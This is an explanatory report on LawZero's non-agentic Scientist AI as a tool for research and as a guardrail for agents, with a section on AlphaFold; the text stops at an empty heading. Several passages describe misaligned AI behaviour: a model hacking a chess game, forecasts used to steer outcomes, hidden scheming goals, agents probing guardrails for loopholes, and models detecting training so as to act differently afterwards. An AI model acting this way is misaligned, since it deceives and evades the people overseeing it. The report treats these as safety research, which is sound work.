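# Using AI to speed up research in health, climate and education while reducing the risks of AI agents

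## The goal, the risk and the kinds of AI system involved

Researchers already use artificial intelligence (AI) to describe data, make predictions, generate designs and optimise processes in fields that include medicine, climate science and genomics, according to the International Science Council's *Types of AI and their use in science* (2025). Meanwhile, the leading AI companies have turned to AI agents, which are systems that plan and act by themselves. Some researchers consider such agents a danger to the public and, in the worst case, to human survival. The practical question is how much of the scientific benefit people can have without the agents.

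Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit that works on AI that is safe by design, in June 2025. Bengio is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who won the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest prize. At the launch, LawZero (2025) said its technology was meant to speed up scientific discovery, oversee AI agents, and advance the understanding of AI's risks. For all three purposes, it wants to build Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

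### Three premises

The position comes down to three premises, though the last is partly a conclusion from the other two:

1. AI can speed up research that matters to people.
2. Speeding up that research does not require general autonomous agents.
3. So people can pursue the goal without adding to the risk from agents, and may even lower that risk.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the UN Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 aims that UN member states adopted in 2015, to identify research that matters to people. Bengio's own examples are narrower. He mentions healthcare and the environment in *Introducing LawZero*, and lists climate change, chronic diseases and pandemics in *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development*. LawZero (2025) named drug discovery when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. None of these three texts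 mentions education. This report includes education because it is one of the UN goals, and it makes a good test of the position because nobody at LawZero picked it as an example.

LawZero opens its home page with misalignment, the failure of AI systems to behave as people intend, rather than with scientific discovery. It also announces there up to $300 million from Canada and Germany for work on safe AI. But on its research page, it lists both scientific breakthroughs and guardrails for agents among the things it expects from Scientist AI.

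Bengio and colleagues argue that research can do without AI agents. They describe research as a cycle in which data suggest several competing theories, an experiment helps to tell them apart, and the result is added to the data. A predictor can weigh the theories and propose experiments with high *information gain*, which are those expected to greatly reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. Humans then run the experiments. The paper adds that specialised systems "might be sufficient (for now)", since most investigations stay within one field.

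In the discussion of *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* on LessWrong, an online forum where people debate AI risk, one participant disputed this, arguing that no system can work out what causes what unless it starts from causal assumptions or acts on the world. Another replied that such assumptions are easy to find, because causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they use causal language. The response was that a system built on human causal language only indexes what humans already know. That would be a serious problem for a predictor that received no results from new experiments. It is a weaker objection to the cycle that Bengio and colleagues describe, because someone other than the AI acts on the world in that cycle.

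Besides the absence of agents, two things support the final premise. First, a trustworthy predictor could serve as a *guardrail*, which estimates the harm of an AI system's proposed action or answer and can block it. Second, Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will find it easier to agree on limits to dangerous AI if they can get many of the benefits more safely. But even if research can be done without agents, that gives laboratories and companies no reason to avoid them if agents turn out to be faster or cheaper.

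Bengio has become somewhat more open to agents. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes a podcast on global problems, he said that the step after the guardrail is an agentic Scientist AI, built on the honest predictor and with the same kind of safety guarantees. His reason was that the world is demanding agents. This doesn't undermine the claim about science, but it makes the non-agentic system look more like an intermediate stage than the final goal.

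### Agency and its parts

*Agency* is the degree to which an AI system can pursue goals by acting. Bengio and colleagues divide it into three parts, each a matter of degree:

- *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.
- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system, and so the reach of its effects on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome has none, however intelligent.
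- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess program has it, since its design favours winning over losing. A classifier that developers train only to fit the observed data does not, but it would acquire a preference if they artificially gave one class double weight.

They claim that a system needs intelligence, goals and affordances to cause the loss of control they fear, and that removing any one of these would deal with most of the danger. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, drop the goals and have almost no affordances beyond reporting probabilities. *Narrow AI*, a system for one domain or task, limits the intelligence instead.

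Other researchers define agency differently. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that the field has no consensus on the definition. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) emphasizes persistence, meaning that an agent keeps running and accumulates experience that shapes what it does later. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025), which concerns agents built on large language models, deliberately leaves out intelligence. Its three dimensions are how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how stubbornly it pursues a goal despite obstacles. By this definition, a robot in a drug laboratory could be as agentic as a general assistant but less capable. For scientific tools, the definition that includes intelligence seems more useful, because a specialised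 tool's safety, if it is safe, comes largely from how little knowledge it has outside its field.

A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raised a harder objection. An AI could be trained simply to classify chess moves by quality, but treating its outputs as moves would give you a chess-playing agent without changing the model. This seems right, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do to reach some goal and have other software carry out the answers. A system's agency therefore depends on the software around the model and the permissions people give it, as well as on the model's training.

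### Two different dangers

*Agentic risk* is the risk of harm from an AI system that pursues goals its users did not intend, up to loss of human control. In one example Bengio gives, an AI model facing certain defeat at chess hacked the computer to win. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) traces such behaviour to ordinary training, in which developers first have a model imitate human text and then reward it for answers that users approve of. Either step can produce goals that nobody asked for. Bengio wrote in his 2025 op-ed that the known cases came from controlled experiments and had no major consequences, but LawZero now writes of "serious real-world incidents".

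*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, whether or not the system has agency. One example from Bengio and colleagues is a user who exploits Scientist AI to design a bioweapon. The system would need no goals of its own, because the user supplies them. Such misuse is hard to prevent because the knowledge and tools involved are *dual-use*, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A virologist's expertise, for example, helps to make vaccines but could also help to make weapons.

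Misuse can also create agentic risk, as when somebody deliberately turns a predictor into an unguarded agent. Bengio and colleagues propose guardrails, security measures and laws against this, and they say that technical solutions alone will not be enough.

The final premise is limited because it covers only agentic risk. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that his guarantee covers harm that an AI does "of its own accord", not harm done by bad people who use it. He also said that a small group using AI to seize power is now probably more likely than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to avoid loss of control. If he is right, a research programme could add nothing to agentic risk and still not reduce the risk of the more likely catastrophe. It could even make misuse worse, because a better scientific tool is also more useful to people who would misuse it.

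### Four kinds of system

A *narrow predictor* answers one type of question. For example, AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence. A *generative design tool* proposes new objects, such as molecules or materials, that should score well on some measure. Generative flow networks, developed by researchers around Bengio in Montréal, can propose candidate molecules, each with a probability proportional to its score. A *general non-agentic predictor*, such as Scientist AI, would give probabilities for answers in any field. Scientist AI is still mostly a plan.

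An *AI research agent* plans and carries out several steps of a research project by itself, such as reading, analysis and choosing experiments. FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, builds "AI scientists" to automate and speed up basic science that improves human health. It shares much of LawZero's goal but pursues it with agents, which Bengio and colleagues hope to make unnecessary. *Embodied Science* (2026) describes a more ambitious, persistent agent that reads the instruments, controls the laboratory equipment and revises its strategy as results come in.

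| Kind of system | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow predictor | One domain | Returns a prediction | None |
| Generative design tool | Usually one domain | Returns candidate designs | Towards a score that people choose |
| General non-agentic predictor | Any domain | Returns a probability | None, by design |
| AI research agent | Broad | Software and data, sometimes laboratory equipment | Towards a research task, over many steps |

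The design tool is a slightly awkward fit because, under the strict definition, favouring high-scoring molecules counts as a preference and so gives it some goal-directedness. Its agency stays low because its knowledge covers only one domain and it can only print candidates. Connecting it to a robot that makes and tests the molecules would increase its affordances. Bengio and colleagues think people might operate such narrow agents safely if the agents' capabilities stay limited enough, but they do not claim that the risk disappears.

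### Faster research and wider use

AI can do a lot of good without speeding up research. In *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Bengio (2025) credits AI with helping to develop new drugs and improve weather models, and with personalising treatments and optimising renewable energy systems. The first two produce something new, while the others mostly put existing knowledge to wider use. The difference is even greater in education, where a tutoring program can teach thousands of pupils by methods that teachers have known for decades, and researchers may learn nothing new about how people learn. Wider use may well be worth more to the people concerned, but it isn't evidence that AI speeds up research.

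Where AI does speed up research, how much faster does the whole project go? Suppose that a project takes one unit of time. AI affects a share $p$ of that time and shortens that share by a factor $s$. The affected part now takes $p/s$, the rest still takes $1-p$, and so

$$\text{total speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a whole program runs when only part of it is sped up.

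As $s$ grows, $p/s$ shrinks towards zero but $1-p$ stays the same, so the total speed-up never exceeds $1/(1-p)$. FutureHouse claims that its AI Scientist can do in one day what takes human scientists six months, which would put $s$ at about 180. If that claim is true for steps that make up 30% of a project, the whole project goes about 1.43 times as fast. A tool that only triples the speed of half the project speeds up the whole project more, by a factor of 1.5.

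The share $p$ varies widely between fields. MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025) lists reviewing publications, designing experiments and analysing data among the tasks that take up more of scientists' time as research grows more complex. AI can plausibly shorten all three. Testing is harder to speed up in some fields than in others. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) points out that checking a candidate solution in mathematics costs almost nothing and is often instant, whereas each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative. If patients need two years to show an effect, the clinical trial takes two years, whether a person or an AI proposed the drug. Such a trial is a *bottleneck*, a step of research or deployment that AI does not shorten and that therefore limits the total speed-up.

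The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that AI doesn't change which steps are needed. This is too pessimistic in one respect, because AI can shorten laboratory work without carrying it out. If a predictor picks more informative experiments and the laboratory needs half as many, the laboratory work takes less time and $p$ increases.

The same arithmetic can support the case for agents. An agent that also handles the work between the steps, or runs the laboratory at night, affects a larger share of the project than a predictor that only responds to queries. If the predictor affected 40% of the project's time and the agent 60% (made-up figures), the project could go at most about 1.7 times as fast with the predictor and 2.5 times as fast with the agent. Research might go noticeably faster with agents even if it doesn't require them, and the difference in practice will vary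 by field.

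## LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues published the plan for Scientist AI in February 2025, four months before Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero. Most of them then worked at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. They deliberately left equations out of the plan. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues provided the mathematics in the summer of 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they also revised the design and argued that training is very unlikely to make it dangerous.

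### From text to probabilities

A language model that imitates human text often repeats common claims even when they are false, and it also learns how people flatter, bargain and lie. Scientist AI would learn from the same text but try to explain it rather than imitate it.

First, software would turn every source into statements that are either true or false, a conversion that Bengio and colleagues call *contextualization*. Some of these statements are *factual observations*: direct measurements, the output of programs that have been run, and proven theorems. Nearly everything else becomes a *communication act*, a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. In the 2026 paper, they take an example from the website of the Flat Earth Society, which stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The training data can include the fact that the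 society wrote this, but the system has to estimate for itself whether the Earth accelerates upward.

During training, the system would have to explain each statement of the form "someone wrote X" by considering "X is true" as a possible cause, along with others such as the writer's motives. Statisticians call such unobserved causes *latent variables*. Suppose forty chemists report that a compound dissolves in water. If it does, that one fact explains all forty reports, whereas a system that modeled only chemists' writing habits would have to account for each report separately. Bengio and colleagues expect training to favor the simpler explanation. A user could then ask whether the compound dissolves in water, instead of what a chemist would probably write about it.

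This could go wrong where people share a mistake. If every source repeats the same error and no measurement contradicts it, "X is true" is a short explanation of what they wrote. Each claim's source and date would help the system to discount unreliable authors, but not much if all the authors are wrong in the same way. It is also unclear how well the system would understand "X is true" in a field such as history, where it would see almost only communication acts. Bengio and colleagues reply that the latent variables give it practice in every field where people make claims, but they treat this as an assumption that still needs testing.

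The next part is the *world model*, which generates theories that could explain the data. A theory here is a causal model, written in words, mathematics or code, of which facts bring about which others. Each theory $T$ receives a weight that depends on the data $D$:

$$P(T \mid D) \;\propto\; 2^{-L(T)} \times P(D \mid T)$$

$L(T)$ is the length of the theory in bits, and $P(D \mid T)$ is the probability of seeing these data if the theory is true. The result is the *posterior*, the theory's probability after taking the data into account. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight. A theory ten bits longer than its rival therefore starts out 1,024 times less probable, and must make the data 1,024 times more probable for the two to end up equally probable.

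The *inference machine* answers questions. Given a question $x$ and a possible answer $y$, it would ideally average the predictions of all the theories, weighted by their posteriors:

$$P(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(y \mid x, T)$$

This simple version assumes that the question itself provides no evidence about which theory is right. No computer could go through every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the sum. The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Ordinary training can produce a network that relies on only one of several equally good explanations, which makes its answers look more certain than the data justify.

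Bengio and colleagues use the board game Go to explain why they separate the theories from the answers. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. They think science is similar, since physical laws are short but working out what they imply for a particular molecule takes a lot of computation. If so, the system needs real data mainly to find the theories. It could then practise on questions that the world model generates, and more computing power would improve its answers even without new data. Its answers would get closer to the right probabilities given the data, but those probabilities may still be far from the truth. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that this approach has worked best in games, where the programmers know the rules, and less well where the system has to learn the rules.

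The 2026 version changes some of the system's parts. A network called the Predictor supplies all the probabilities, and a second network, the Explainer, suggests statements that might be worth considering. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer could suggest a sketch of a proof. The Predictor would estimate how likely each step is to hold, and the two together should give a better answer than the Predictor's first guess. The user would see the sketch as well as the probability. The team's overview of this version on LawZero's *Research* page describes a generator that a neutral estimator holds accountable, so that the generator never evaluates its own suggestions.

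### Choosing the next experiment

Each research cycle would start from the posterior probabilities of the competing theories. An experiment generator would propose experiments to distinguish between the theories, and a guardrail would filter out dangerous or unethical proposals. Humans would then run or simulate the rest, and the results would update the probabilities.

The generator needs a measure of how useful an experiment is likely to be. Uncertainty about which theory is right can be expressed as an *entropy*, in bits:

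$$H(T) = -\sum_T P(T)\log_2 P(T)$$

For two equally likely theories, this comes to exactly 1 bit. The information gain of an experiment $e$ is the entropy now, minus the entropy that will remain on average once the result $r$ is in:

$$IG(e) = H(T) - \sum_r P(r \mid e)\, H(T \mid r, e)$$

Suppose that a field of wheat is failing and there are two theories, a fungus and a shortage of zinc, each with a probability of 0.5. A researcher could spray part of the field with fungicide. If the fungus theory is right, the sprayed wheat recovers with a probability of 0.9, and if the zinc theory is right, with a probability of 0.1. Recovery then has an overall probability of 0.5, and it would raise the fungus theory to 0.9. No recovery would lower it to 0.1. In both cases the remaining entropy is

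$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

and so the experiment yields about 0.53 bits.

Alternatively, the researcher could check whether a plant's leaves are yellow, which has a probability of 0.6 under the fungus theory and 0.4 under the zinc theory. The probability of the fungus theory then moves only to 0.6 or 0.4, which leaves 0.97 bits of entropy, a gain of 0.03 bits. One spraying test gives odds of 9 to 1 for one of the theories. To exceed those odds by checking leaves, the researcher would need six more results favoring one theory than favoring the other, which takes about 25 plants on average if each plant counts as independent evidence.

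Two experiments are easy to compare, but a real research field has far too many possible experiments to list. Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, can propose theories and experiments the same way they propose molecules, in proportion to a score. For theories, the score is prior times likelihood, so the network proposes them in proportion to their posteriors without first summing over all theories. For experiments, the score is the information gain. In the wheat example, the network would propose the spraying about 95% of the time and the leaves about 5%.

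A GFlowNet proposes some lower-scoring experiments because it is meant to find all the good ones, whereas a system that only looks for the highest score tends to find one good answer and stay there. Having several candidates is useful when the laboratory can run twenty different experiments at once, or when the top candidate turns out to be impractical.

The network can still miss theories. Bengio and colleagues compare its task to finding all the mountains in the world with only an altimeter. You can guess from the terrain where another mountain might be, but you can't be sure you have found them all without visiting every spot. They suggest giving the system every theory that human scientists have proposed, so that it at least doesn't overlook a known one. Missing theories matter for information gain because the formula only counts uncertainty among the theories under consideration. If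 the wheat is dying of a virus and none of those theories involves one, the spraying test will still appear to yield half a bit.

Information gain also doesn't account for the time and money a test takes. A test that yields 0.5 bits in two years may be less useful than one that yields 0.1 bits in an afternoon, at least if the researchers can vary and repeat the quick one. The obvious remedy is to divide the gain by the time or money required, though someone then has to estimate that too.

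Researchers have used GFlowNets to generate causal theories roughly in proportion to their posterior probabilities. But Bengio and colleagues note that each theory covered a single domain and was short enough to be generated by a network much smaller than the leading AI models. Nobody had shown that the method scales to general science.

### The same probabilities as a guardrail

LawZero presents Scientist AI as both a research tool and a guardrail for AI agents because a system that can estimate the probability of any consequence of an action could serve both purposes. A researcher could ask how likely a result is if someone runs a certain experiment, and a supervisor could ask how likely some harm is if an agent takes a certain action.

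The averaging over theories matters even more here. Suppose that an agent wants to change the settings of a hospital's computer network, and two explanations fit everything known about that network equally well. Under one, the change causes serious harm with a probability of 10%, and under the other with a probability of 0.1%. The average is about 5%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% blocks the change. A system that had arbitrarily settled on the second explanation would have let it through. (The numbers are invented, but the problem is common.)

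In the 2026 version, the guardrail compares the risk of harm from releasing an answer with the risk from withholding it. Let $H$ now stand for the harmful event. The system estimates the log-odds of $H$, which is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, once assuming it releases the answer and once assuming it withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a threshold $\alpha$ or more, the system withholds it. This rule is strict about rare harms because raising a risk from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 40% to 41% adds only about 0.04.

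Bengio and colleagues acknowledge some gaps in the rule. It assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which is often untrue in an emergency ward. Many answers that each stay just below the threshold could also add up to a large risk. The researchers therefore set a second limit on the total risk over the whole period of use, but they leave it to future work to show how the limit on each answer could guarantee the limit on the total.

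A harder problem is that people have to define harm. The same authors concede that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They argue that an imperfect definition is enough because only the guardrail uses it and nothing in training optimises for it. That seems right as long as the system is guarding its own answers. But a capable agent that keeps rephrasing its plans until the guardrail accepts one is in effect searching for loopholes in the definition. Averaging over several readings of "harm" should help, since the guardrail can then block an action that is dangerous under any plausible reading, but it doesn't eliminate the problem.

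Two further conditions limit how far one system can serve both goals. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, or the agent could find ways around it. A predictor could be very useful to biologists long before it met that standard. The 2026 design also requires a minimum share of training to go to questions about harm, so a system trained only on chemistry would not qualify. The two goals share a method and much of the cost, but success in research would not guarantee a working guardrail. Narrow scientific tools, such as those that predict protein structures, can't double as general guardrails, so LawZero would have to build a more general system to achieve both goals.

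### The safety argument of 2026

Averaging and contextualization are meant to make the system accurate. The safety argument depends more on *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. The developers fix the data in advance and adjust the Predictor only to bring it closer to the posterior those data imply. They may not choose between two saved versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release, because a forecast can also come true by influencing people. They can, however, add observed outcomes to the data for a new training run as ordinary observations.

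Bengio and colleagues also say that deployment results must not influence which future Predictors are selected. Taken strictly, this rule would stop a laboratory from dropping a design because its forecasts had done badly in use. It's hard to imagine a laboratory with paying customers keeping to that for long.

One of their examples shows why accuracy alone is not enough. A counter moves one step to the right or left at every tick. The system publishes a forecast for each step, and the forecast affects the outcome. If it gives a step to the right a probability of 70%, that becomes the actual probability. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling in this way. A system with the hidden goal of getting the counter to 10 could forecast that a step to the right is likely whenever the counter is below 10, and that a step to the left is likely whenever it is above 10. Its forecasts would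 be perfectly calibrated even though it was using them to steer the counter.

Consequence invariance would rule this out by symmetry. If you swap left and right throughout, nothing in the past distinguishes the new world from the old one, so the system should swap them in its forecasts too. If it pushes right at position 5, it must push left at position −5. The system whose goal is to reach 10 pushes right at both positions, so it violates this requirement. But a system whose goal is to keep the counter at 0 meets it, because swapping left and right doesn't change that goal. The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which Bengio and colleagues leave open.

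The main theorem concerns the Predictors that training might produce. They call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, using it would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than an agreed limit over the whole period of use. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the correct posterior. The theorem is

$$P(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \;\leq\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

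$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous, and training could make dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, since it just adds up the bands. The real work is in the reasons for thinking that both numbers are small:

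- The harm must be one that a single mistake would not cause. It has to take many wrong estimates that fit together.
- Training must be consequence-invariant, so that nothing in it points towards the dangerous Predictors.
- The prior must be neutral, and nobody must have selected the data in order to steer the system.
- Even a perfect Predictor, with exactly the right posterior, must be safe behind the guardrail. This doesn't follow from the theorem, and developers would have to check it for each use.

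Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Severe harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety estimates for each user, or 10,000 in all. If each error occurred in 1% of Predictors, independently of the others, the share of Predictors that made all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

The paper says that the theorem doesn't assume independence and that the figure is only illustrative, but the figure is so small because it assumes independence. Neural networks tend to make the same mistake wherever the same situation comes up. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that agreeing with a user is harmless could misjudge all 10,000 messages because of that one error, and the share of such Predictors might be nearer to one in a hundred than to $10^{-20{,}000}$. The paper's appendix allows for something similar, saying that dangerous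 Predictors can become much less rare if harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens, and nobody can yet calculate either $R_{\text{shell}}$ or $C_{\text{bad}}$ for a real system. Researchers could show that a claimed value is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but finding none would not show that the value is right.

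A weaker result does not depend on the theorem. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the correct posterior, so if the correct posterior is safe when used with the guardrail, the Predictor is too. This result requires no assumptions about what happens during training, but it gives no guarantee for any Predictor that people could train in practice.

The argument covers only hidden goals in the Predictor itself. It doesn't cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, users who craft questions to trick it, mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors. The theorem also measures harm by the Predictor's own ideal, the posterior, and not by what actually happens. A system that recommends a toxic chemical can therefore count as safe if the data contain no sign that the chemical is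 toxic.

LawZero acknowledges most of these limits in its announcement, calling the result a formal case that rests on assumptions. It also claims that accuracy and safety involve no trade-off. This is at least a reasonable hypothesis about the Predictor's training, because the same objective rewards accuracy and penalises deception. But the claim is too strong for the system as a whole, since a guardrail that withholds answers will sometimes withhold useful ones.

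### Objections and replies

An AI that only answers questions is usually called an *oracle*. The idea is old, and so is the objection that answers change the world. An election forecast, for example, can sway voters. A system with the goal of long-run accuracy might even try to make the world more predictable. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking hypothetical questions about what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer. In the 2026 version, the system instead treats the release of an answer as an event with its own effects, and looks for an answer that stays correct after people have seen it. If there are several, separate code picks one using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as choosing the answer with the lowest risk of harm.

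Under this reply, the neural network no longer chooses which self-fulfilling prediction to make, which is an improvement, but whoever writes the rules now does. The problem hardly arises in much of science, because a forecast doesn't change facts such as the melting point of a new material. It does arise in epidemics, where people stay at home because of a forecast, and in much of economics.

Users could turn the Predictor into an agent. One defence is that the system has no memory, so it can't carry a plan from one answer to the next. But this only prevents accidents, because a user can paste the earlier answers and the latest observations into the next question. The other defence is a guardrail that would block dangerous requests, which works only while the system runs on the computers of someone who wants the guardrail there. Anyone with a copy of the Predictor could run it without one,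 which is presumably why Bengio and colleagues also want security measures and laws. LawZero itself now counts agentic extensions among its research.

Hidden goals might arise even if nobody wants them. In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised the worry that a theory could fit the data well and also contain a schemer with its own aims. Bengio and colleagues reply that a goal takes extra bits to write down, which makes the theory less probable, and that scheming would use up computing power the network needs for its predictions. The first point is weaker than it looks, because any good theory of a world full of agents has to describe how agents work, and a theory that reuses this description may need very few extra bits. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

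The goal could also be hidden in the network's weights while its explanations look sensible. Bengio and colleagues replied in 2026 that the Explainer's statements have to support the final probability, because training penalises incoherent explanations. A network that kept underestimating harm would either reveal this in its explanations or show the rare pattern of coordinated errors that the theorem deals with. They accept that this is only a partial solution, since the network might have beliefs that it can't express in words.

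Contradictory questions could also allow a hidden preference to determine the system's answer. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the conditions in the question are impossible, the ratio is zero divided by zero, so every answer satisfies the training objective equally well. Bengio and colleagues want the system to detect and reject such questions.

The last objection is that even if Scientist AI works, it may lag behind the products of the large AI companies, including agents that carry out research by themselves, in which case few people would use it. Bengio and colleagues reply in their 2026 paper that the software around the Predictor can search databases, run simulations and execute code, as long as it does so to improve the answer to the current question. They also argue that a Predictor could in principle do everything that a language model trained on the same data can do,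 because contextualization only adds information to the text, but they say they haven't tested this.

Even if this claim is true, it concerns what the system could represent, not how hard it would be to build. LawZero would have to label enormous amounts of text and approximate a posterior that is much harder to compute than the next word. It also couldn't start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. The companies have none of these difficulties, and they have far more practice at training large models. Scientist AI could lag behind their models and still be useful for research, because a laboratory may well accept a somewhat weaker tool if its probabilities are more trustworthy. Lagging behind is a bigger problem for the guardrail, because a guardrail that is weaker than the agent it checks fails at its main task.

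### Funding, and what exists so far

Charities and governments fund LawZero. Besides the Gates Foundation, Bengio and colleagues thank Schmidt Futures, the Future of Life Institute and Coefficient Giving for supporting the 2026 work, along with public bodies such as the Canadian research council NSERC and the British research agency ARIA. The funding LawZero has announced from Canada and Germany would make the project much larger. None of these funders needs a product to sell, which makes it easier for LawZero to follow a rule like consequence invariance.

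There is much less to report about working systems. LawZero's research page features three works: the 2025 proposal, a non-technical overview of the design, and a set of experiments on other developers' models. In the experiments, the team disturbed the internal activity of language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while they processed one sentence of a text. It then asked the models which sentence it had disturbed. All of them could tell, often without error. They could also learn, from examples in the prompt, to distinguish two types of disturbance, one that developers have used during training and another that they have sometimes used when running a trained model. The team suggests that a model might use this ability to notice whether it is in training. That gives some support to the fear that a model could behave well in training and differently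 afterwards, but the experiments don't test LawZero's proposed remedy.

The remedy is at an earlier stage. The 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no finished algorithm. It contains no trained Predictor, and its accuracy results hold in the limit of unlimited data and computing power. Bengio and colleagues propose tests. One is to give a system pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask "is X true?" or "did someone write X?", and check that its answers differ in the right way. Another is to translate or paraphrase a question and check whether the probability stays the same.

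LawZero may well have a guardrail before it has a Scientist AI. The short-term plan from 2025 is to fine-tune an existing frontier model to generate explanations and estimate the risk of a request. This guardrail could be useful fairly soon, but the 2026 theorem would not apply to it, because its base model would have learned from human text in the ordinary way. Good results would be evidence for the method, as Bengio and colleagues say of similar experiments, but not for the guarantee.

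Neither paper reports a discovery made with Scientist AI or an experiment that it chose. A first test would need only a prototype. Researchers could give it and a group of specialists the same data from one field, let each choose the next ten experiments, and count how many wrong theories each eliminated.

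## Protein structure prediction and AI-designed medicines

Nobody has yet made a discovery with Scientist AI, but biologists have used a much narrower predictor, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, since 2021, long enough for economists to measure its effect on later research. Drug companies have also begun to test medicines that AI helped to design, and a few of these medicines have reached phase 3, usually the last stage of trials before approval.

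### What AlphaFold takes in and puts out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA. Finding the shape by experiment takes months to years and may cost $100,000 or more, as Hill and Stein (2026) report in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Since the 1970s, laboratories have published about 130,000 unique structures, less than 0.1% of the proteins in the sequence databases.

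Checking every possible shape of a protein by computer would take far too long. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about $10^{47}$ possible shapes. At $10^{13}$ shapes a second, checking them all would take $10^{34}$ seconds, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

AlphaFold 2, the version that biologists adopted in 2021, uses a protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other organisms. The related sequences give clues to the protein's shape. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may do harm unless the other changes too, so pairs that change together across many species are probably close to each other in the folded protein.

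*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network uses these traces. The network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another with an entry for each pair of amino acids, and repeatedly uses each table to update the other. When it updates the pairs, it considers three amino acids at a time because their distances have to be consistent: if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at the same point, then moves and rotates them into a shape. The whole network then runs again on its own output to refine it. It outputs the position of every atom except the hydrogens, plus a confidence score for each amino acid.

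The network learned to do this from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. For more training data, Jumper and colleagues used it to predict the structures of about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on those and the experimental structures.

AlphaFold 2 competed in 2020 in CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet released. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method. Its median error was 1.46 ångströms on a larger set of structures released after it was trained, so its accuracy wasn't limited to the contest.

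AlphaFold was trained only to make accurate predictions about proteins, so it has no goals, and it can only return coordinates. People choose which protein to examine, and what they do with the prediction has no effect on the network. AlphaFold adds nothing to the risk from AI agents, whatever research it speeds up.

AlphaFold 3 is a generative model that starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs. The generative method can invent a neat structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. To counter this, the developers trained the model partly on predictions from an earlier version, which draws such stretches as long loose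 loops.

By August 2026, DeepMind had dissolved the AlphaFold team, though AlphaFold's prediction server and free database of more than 200 million structures remain online. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (Randolph, 2026), CASP co-founder John Moult said he wasn't surprised, because the team had done what it set out to do. But many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or which molecules will bind to them.

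Callaway and Naddaf (2026), in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*, describe an atlas of predictions even larger than AlphaFold's, produced with an open-source tool called ESMFold2. Such databases also need updating. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025), in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database*, found that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures, about 3%, conflicted with the latest sequence data.

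### What it changed in later research

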